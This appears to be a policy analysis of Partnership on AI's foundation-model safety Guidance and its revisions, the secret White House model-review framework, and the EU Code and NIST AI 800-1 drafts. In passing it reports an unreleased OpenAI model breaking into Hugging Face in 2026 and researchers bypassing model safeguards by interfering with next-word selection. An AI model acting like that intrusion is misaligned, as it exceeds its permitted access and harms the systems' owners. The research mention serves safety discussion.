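The text offers mixed evidence of company influence. Companies would probably have chosen several of its features, such as the optional wording of the key ingredient list and the freedom to set their own threshold for labour-market harm. But they are unlikely to have asked for its provisions on independent audits, a living wage for data workers and reports on energy use. Vague wording may have come from companies that wanted flexibility, or from drafters who knew that the document had to suit many kinds of provider.

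The companies also had different interests. The advice against publishing the weights of frontier models suits providers that sell API access but is awkward for a company that publishes its weights. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta and was vice-chair of the board, nevertheless praised the Guidance, especially its coverage of open release. Some disagreements may therefore have been between companies, in which case the eight company members were less united than one might assume from their number.

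### What only the providers know

The usual defence of company involvement is that providers know things nobody else does. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes this point about regulation in general, saying that AI companies have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack.

This is convincing on some questions. Only a few organisations have trained a frontier model, and they know how early a forecast of its abilities becomes useful and how often a safety filter blocks a harmless request. Without that knowledge, a committee of academics could easily have asked for a test that takes longer than training the model. Partnership on AI saw the Guidance partly as a chance for providers to share their "emerging internal best practices" with one another.

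This argument is less convincing on how strict the guidance should be. A company may know better than anyone that a fourth week of outside testing would cost it $2 million, but it has no special insight into whether the public's safety is worth that much. "Unworkable" can mean that something is technically impossible or that it would delay a launch.

Drafters can partly separate real constraints from excuses by asking for evidence. If a company claims that a practice is impossible but a competitor already follows it, the company should have to explain the difference. Including several companies helps, since an OpenAI employee can spot a weak excuse from Google faster than a civil servant can. This check fails when all the companies want to avoid the same expense.

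Former employees, government testers and academic groups that train smaller models also have some of the relevant knowledge, but what they know about the newest systems is incomplete and quickly goes out of date. Drafters can still rely on them for a first version and show it to the companies afterwards.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies most on companies' expertise. President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed this one-page voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board, but contains no detailed technical standards for the auditors to test against. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

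Officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could then confirm that a company meets its standards even if no one outside the industry has judged whether they are high enough.

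### The unpublished American framework

The US government also has a framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, as the president's June 2026 executive order called for. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law firm's blog.

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

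Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that the government had generally left smaller companies and open-source developers out of its conversations. The division wasn't strict, because some smaller companies attended the August meeting and Meta has published the weights of many of its models.

Most public information about the framework comes from anonymous sources, who told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release.

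The framework doesn't apply to open-source developers, but some of them are still concerned about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. They also worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. A hospital choosing between two systems, for example, might well pick the reviewed one without knowing what the review involved. Some people think the exclusion will instead help open-source developers catch up, since they avoid the review.

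In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories range from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that the government may have to keep some parts secret, but they worry that sharing the rest with only the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators.

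The government has a reasonable case for hiding the tests, because a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. But publishing the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the rules for choosing early users doesn't carry the same risk. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that a White House spokesperson, when asked about unclassified material, said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which doesn't explain why the material should be withheld.

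Secrecy may also defeat the purpose of a voluntary review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies officials haven't briefed will decline to take part because they know too little about it. The public can't judge the reviews by their results either. As CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the findings, or even reveal that a review took place. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

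Partnership on AI's closed drafting did limited damage to outsiders compared with the White House meeting. Start-ups that had no part in writing the Guidance could still read all 22 guidelines on the day they came out and object to any of them, whereas a start-up that missed the meeting can't find out whether its next model is covered.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework's text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

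The Office of the National Cyber Director said in a letter of 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post based on the letter and its index, reports that one of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages. One of them, Exemption 5, protects certain communications within and between government agencies. This exemption seems a poor fit for a framework that officials went over with OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia four days later, though the government could argue that the companies saw a different version.

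## Public comment and revision

Partnership on AI released the Guidance for public comment on 24 October 2023 and accepted comments from anyone until 15 January 2024. It said in its press release that it expected to publish an updated version in spring 2024. The update came in two parts, a paper on open models in July and three checklists in November.

### The main message

Partnership on AI says the comments showed that responsibility for safety extends beyond the provider as models become easier to get and adapt. The 2023 text contained advice only for providers.

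Partnership on AI doesn't appear to have published the comments, their number, or its reasons for accepting some and rejecting others. Someone who had asked for a deadline for incident reports, for example, would see that the 2024 text has none but couldn't find out why.

It is also hard to tell how much the comments changed Partnership on AI's plans. Partnership on AI had already promised, in an October 2023 overview, to explore how organisations along the value chain should share responsibility. The commenters may have made this more urgent or just agreed with it.

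Starting with open models made sense because they were a growing share of releases. *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, an April 2024 post by Partnership on AI, cited Stanford's AI Index, which found that 65.7% of the 149 foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 33.3% in 2021. Fifty experts attended the workshop with GitHub that month, and Partnership on AI promised detailed findings before the AI Seoul Summit in May. It published them on 11 July, with the 15 mitigations for providers and other organisations.

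The July findings were tentative. In a summary table labelled "Initial Workshop Consensus", Partnership on AI put question marks beside some organisations to show that their role "merits exploration". Its November checklist lists most of them as secondary actors, without explaining how it decided this.

The new checklist's 15 mitigations also omit the pay of data workers, although all the older lists on the website have a guideline on it. A provider that downloads the checklist and skips the website could easily assume that this guideline doesn't apply to open models.

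### Frontier models under restricted release

The website's practice lists seem to date from 2023. They still give Bard as an example of a chatbot, and Google renamed Bard in February 2024. Readers can therefore compare them with the November 2024 checklists.

The revision changed almost nothing for frontier models under restricted release. Partnership on AI kept all 22 guidelines in the same order and left the wording of the 63 baseline practices almost unchanged, so a provider that had followed the 2023 list had nothing new to do.

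The differences are in the text around the practices. They include a looser test for the frontier tier ("at least some" of the criteria) and a new label, "agentic AI", for the criterion on acting in the real world. But Partnership on AI added no practices for agents. If a customer's agent deletes the wrong files, the provider still has only the general advice to monitor for unintended uses and respond when it finds a problem.

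The definition of a provider also changed, perhaps by accident. In 2023 a provider was an organisation that trains models others may build on. In 2024 it became one that trains models and distributes "their components (such as model weights)". Meta fits that definition, but a company that sells access through an API doesn't distribute its weights. Read literally, the definition excludes the companies for which Partnership on AI wrote the restricted and closed checklists. The July paper describes open-model providers in similar terms, so the drafters probably reused its wording.

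In 2023, Partnership on AI wanted the Guidance to complement regulation. In 2024, it also wanted to inform new rules, including the EU Code. The guidelines remained voluntary, but Partnership on AI now described them as setting "more extensive requirements" for more capable models, where it had earlier written of "suggested guidelines".

### Closed models

The list for closed frontier models changed much more. The website has 22 baseline practices for these models, and the checklist from Partnership on AI has 26.

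| Subject | Website list | 2024 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from building the model into unexpected products | Not mentioned | Baseline |
| Forecasting abilities before development | Not mentioned | Baseline |
| Trying the model in a limited setting first | In the guideline's description, but not a practice | Baseline |
| Security against leaks and theft | Heading only, with the wrong text | Baseline |
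| Pre-systems card | Baseline, under the security heading | Not mentioned |
| Red teaming by outside experts | Recommended | Baseline |
| Disclosing red-team findings | In the guideline's description, but not a practice | Baseline |
| Environmental impact | Monitor development | Monitor and report on development and deployment |

Its eight guidelines match those in the restricted checklist word for word, which is another sign that the drafters simply shortened that checklist, although the change looks like a decision to make the list stricter. Outside red teaming could have become a baseline practice because somebody thought closed models needed it, or because it was part of the copied text. The checklists don't include a list of changes, which would have settled this.

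The meaning of "closed" also changed. Partnership on AI first used the term for models in confidential development before a possible release, but in November 2024 it used the term for models that companies build into products without releasing them. The closed checklist keeps the old heading, "Closed Development", so a company has to look in the other two checklists or the accompanying blog post to learn the new meaning.

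A video platform might use a frontier model to choose what people see in their feeds. The model is closed under the 2024 description, but the website's question is whether only staff and a few outside testers have access. The platform could answer "yes" because nobody else can query the model, or "no" because millions of people use the product that contains it. The website does cover a company that is still testing a model before launch, which the 2024 description leaves out.

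A company that selects "frontier" and "closed" on the website still gets the older list, while one that downloads the checklist gets the newer one. The website's update log has no entries after July 2024, so a visitor might not learn that the checklists exist.

### After November 2024

Partnership on AI doesn't appear to have revised the Guidance since. Its *Workstream* page for the project still listed nothing newer in August 2026. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) covers its work on foundation models and the EU Code but mentions no new version.

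Partnership on AI came to treat agents as a separate subject. In November 2024 it called them a "significant next step" in its work, and its topic page on agents lists three publications from September 2025. In one, about detecting an agent's failures in real time, it argues that the risk depends on how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do.

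Whether an agent's actions can be undone would be a better basis for the frontier tier than the present yes-or-no question of whether it acts in the real world. The Guidance treats an agent that books restaurant tables the same as one that moves money between bank accounts, even though a diner can cancel a booking and a bank may never recover the money.

The newer research also affects guideline 12, on monitoring. In a later report, Partnership on AI found that software frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records companies need to monitor the agents. A revised guideline could ask providers to make sure those records exist. Partnership on AI has done much of the research for this revision, but it hasn't connected the results to the Guidance.

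Partnership on AI announced four next steps in October 2023, and some of its later work is clearly part of them. In 2025, for example, it published a report that builds on the Guidance and gives more than 70 examples of how organisations collect and document information on their models' effects.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bring together a group to apply the Guidance, with yearly case examples or analysis | Progress reports in 2025 and 2026, but apparently no case examples |
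| Offer practical ways to put the guidelines into operation | Checklists that mostly repeat the practices, and the examples of documentation |
| Explore how to share responsibility along the value chain | The workshop, the July paper and the checklist for open models |
| Keep the model and release categories up to date | New wording in November 2024, apparently nothing since |

Partnership on AI kept the third promise fully and the first two in part. The fourth promise matters most for a tiered system, because a provider that chooses the wrong tier gets the wrong practices. The website's examples still include GPT-4 and Bard, which do little to help a provider choose a tier for a model in 2026.

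Money may be part of the explanation. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* reports that a CSET grant provided seed funding for the organisation's work on monitoring agents. Funders would probably rather support a new project on agents than the upkeep of a document from 2023.

There is also a decent case for leaving most of the Guidance alone. Companies need time to build procedures around a text, and frequent changes would give them an excuse to wait for the next version. The general wording makes many practices hard to check, but it also helps them stay relevant, since red teaming and internal evaluation are as sensible now as in 2023. A useful revision could be short, but it would need to update the questions for the tiers, add practices for agents and write a proper list for closed models.

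### Discrimination in the EU Code

The EU Code and NIST's AI 800-1 both went through successive published drafts, so readers can follow a provision from one draft to the next. The question of whether discrimination belongs in a document about severe risks from AI came up in both.

The first draft of the EU Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside others such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The second draft, a month later, narrowed it to large-scale illegal discrimination. In the third draft, from March 2025, the chairs made it a risk that signatories could consider rather than one that they all had to assess.

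Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that the chairs were making protection of fundamental rights optional. The final Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but discrimination isn't among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

The drafts don't record who asked for the change. Providers had an interest in a shorter list and met regularly with the chairs, but that doesn't prove they requested the change. The chairs may have reasoned that discrimination is easier to find in a particular use, such as a hiring tool, than in the underlying model, and that other European laws already cover many of those uses.

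Public drafts at least let objectors see in March what the chairs had removed and complain before the text was final. The pre-systems card, however, was removed from the Guidance's closed list without a public draft, so no one could object beforehand.

The process also ran late. In November 2024, Partnership on AI expected drafting to continue into April 2025, but the final Code came out in July. The AI Board and the Commission then approved it.

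### Comments on NIST AI 800-1

NIST's first draft, from July 2024, already explicitly excluded discrimination, along with bias and hallucination (when a model makes things up). The draft was about deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons and sexual images of children.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the research institute Data & Society objected in a joint response, pointing out that people can also misuse a model to discriminate. They cited researchers who bypassed safeguards by interfering with how models choose the next word. The researchers could then get the models to answer requests such as one for a video game that rewards violence against minorities.

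Second, they argued that the harms on NIST's list affect some groups more than others. Non-consensual intimate images mostly show women and LGBTQ+ people. Automated filters for training data already remove a disproportionate number of images of LGBTQ+ people, so a careless safeguard against intimate images could harm one of the groups it is meant to protect. A developer that treats discrimination as a separate subject might not test for this.

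NIST can reasonably say that it covers bias elsewhere, but that doesn't answer the point about filters, because a developer following the misuse guidelines would build those filters. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a post by the browser maker Mozilla about its own comments, says NIST meant the draft to build on its existing AI Risk Management Framework, which deals with harmful bias. A document about everything would also be harder to use.

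CDT and Data & Society also wanted developers to warn downstream companies that tests on a foundation model may reveal little about the finished product. Their example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, which could be a warning sign of manipulation in a product that influences people's political choices but hardly matters in one that sets reminders. They also asked NIST to clarify how developers decide what level of risk is tolerable, which the Guidance also leaves unclear.

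In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST added practices for other organisations in the supply chain and more material on open models. It also added appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, and kept the document's focus on deliberate misuse.

CDT and Data & Society got some of what they wanted on downstream companies, though other commenters may have asked for the same thing. They did not get the broader scope that was their first request. Partnership on AI had received similar feedback about responsibility beyond the provider a few months earlier. Because different groups independently told both sets of drafters that they had left out the same organisations, the criticism is probably right.

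NIST took comments on the second draft until March 2025 but doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Companies can still use the draft, but a customer or auditor who cites it has a weaker argument, because the company can reply that NIST never finalized it.

### Answering comments

When US agencies make binding rules, they generally have to respond to significant comments. Organizations that issue voluntary guidance can publish a new version without explaining it. If they do, people who spent weeks on a detailed comment may not bother next time.

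Drafters could give short but useful answers by grouping similar comments and publishing a table with each request, the decision and a sentence or two of reasons. Partnership on AI could have written, for example, that some commenters wanted a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and that it declined because regulators hadn't agreed on what counts as an incident. Others could then have challenged that reason, or raised the request again once the law changed.

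Published answers would also make company influence easier to see. Readers would notice if the drafters accepted every request from large providers and rejected every request from workers' groups. Some commenters might want to stay anonymous, but the drafters could still state what kind of organisation made each request.

### What should trigger a revision

The simplest trigger for a revision is a fixed date. If Partnership on AI had promised to review the Guidance every October, the 2025 review would have come three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, and that release would have given the drafters a good reason to reconsider the question about acting in the real world.

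They would also have had six months to read *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on how an internal system's safeguards and permissions can differ from those of the version outsiders use, and how companies can use it to automate their own AI research. A list for closed models with proper advice on monitoring could then have been ready well before OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

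A fixed date for yearly review is easy to remember and hard to argue with. But if a new ability appeared just after a review, reviewers would not consider it for almost a year, and a yearly review can become a formality that changes nothing of substance.

The second possible trigger is a capability result. Partnership on AI could promise to revise the frontier questions once half of the general-purpose models released in the previous six months qualify for that tier. It could check this from public product pages. For dangerous abilities, the trigger has to come one level early. Otherwise drafters will still be revising their guidelines when a model reaches the dangerous level, as OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in August 2026 when Astra might already have been Critical.

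This kind of trigger has the same weakness as other rules based on tests: a company may not publish the result, or may not yet have released the important model. The test that drafters choose could also soon go out of date, and the trigger might then go off too early or not at all.

An incident can also prompt revision. The break-in at Hugging Face was a clear reason to review the closed list, which has no guideline on monitoring or incident reporting. An incident shows where the advice failed and makes it easier to get companies' attention, but by then someone has already been harmed. Drafters may also focus on preventing the last incident while a different one develops elsewhere.

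It is probably best to review the guidelines every year, or sooner if capability results or incidents give reason to. An early review could cover only the guidelines affected. After the break-in, for instance, Partnership on AI could have given itself 60 days to decide whether to add monitoring to the closed list, without reopening the guidelines on energy use or data workers' pay. Companies would have less to read, and the drafters wouldn't need another year of workshops.

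Drafters should number each version, list its changes, and update the website and downloadable checklists on the same day. If they decide to leave a guideline unchanged, they should publish that decision with its date. Providers could then tell whether an unchanged guideline was checked last month or has not been reviewed since 2023.
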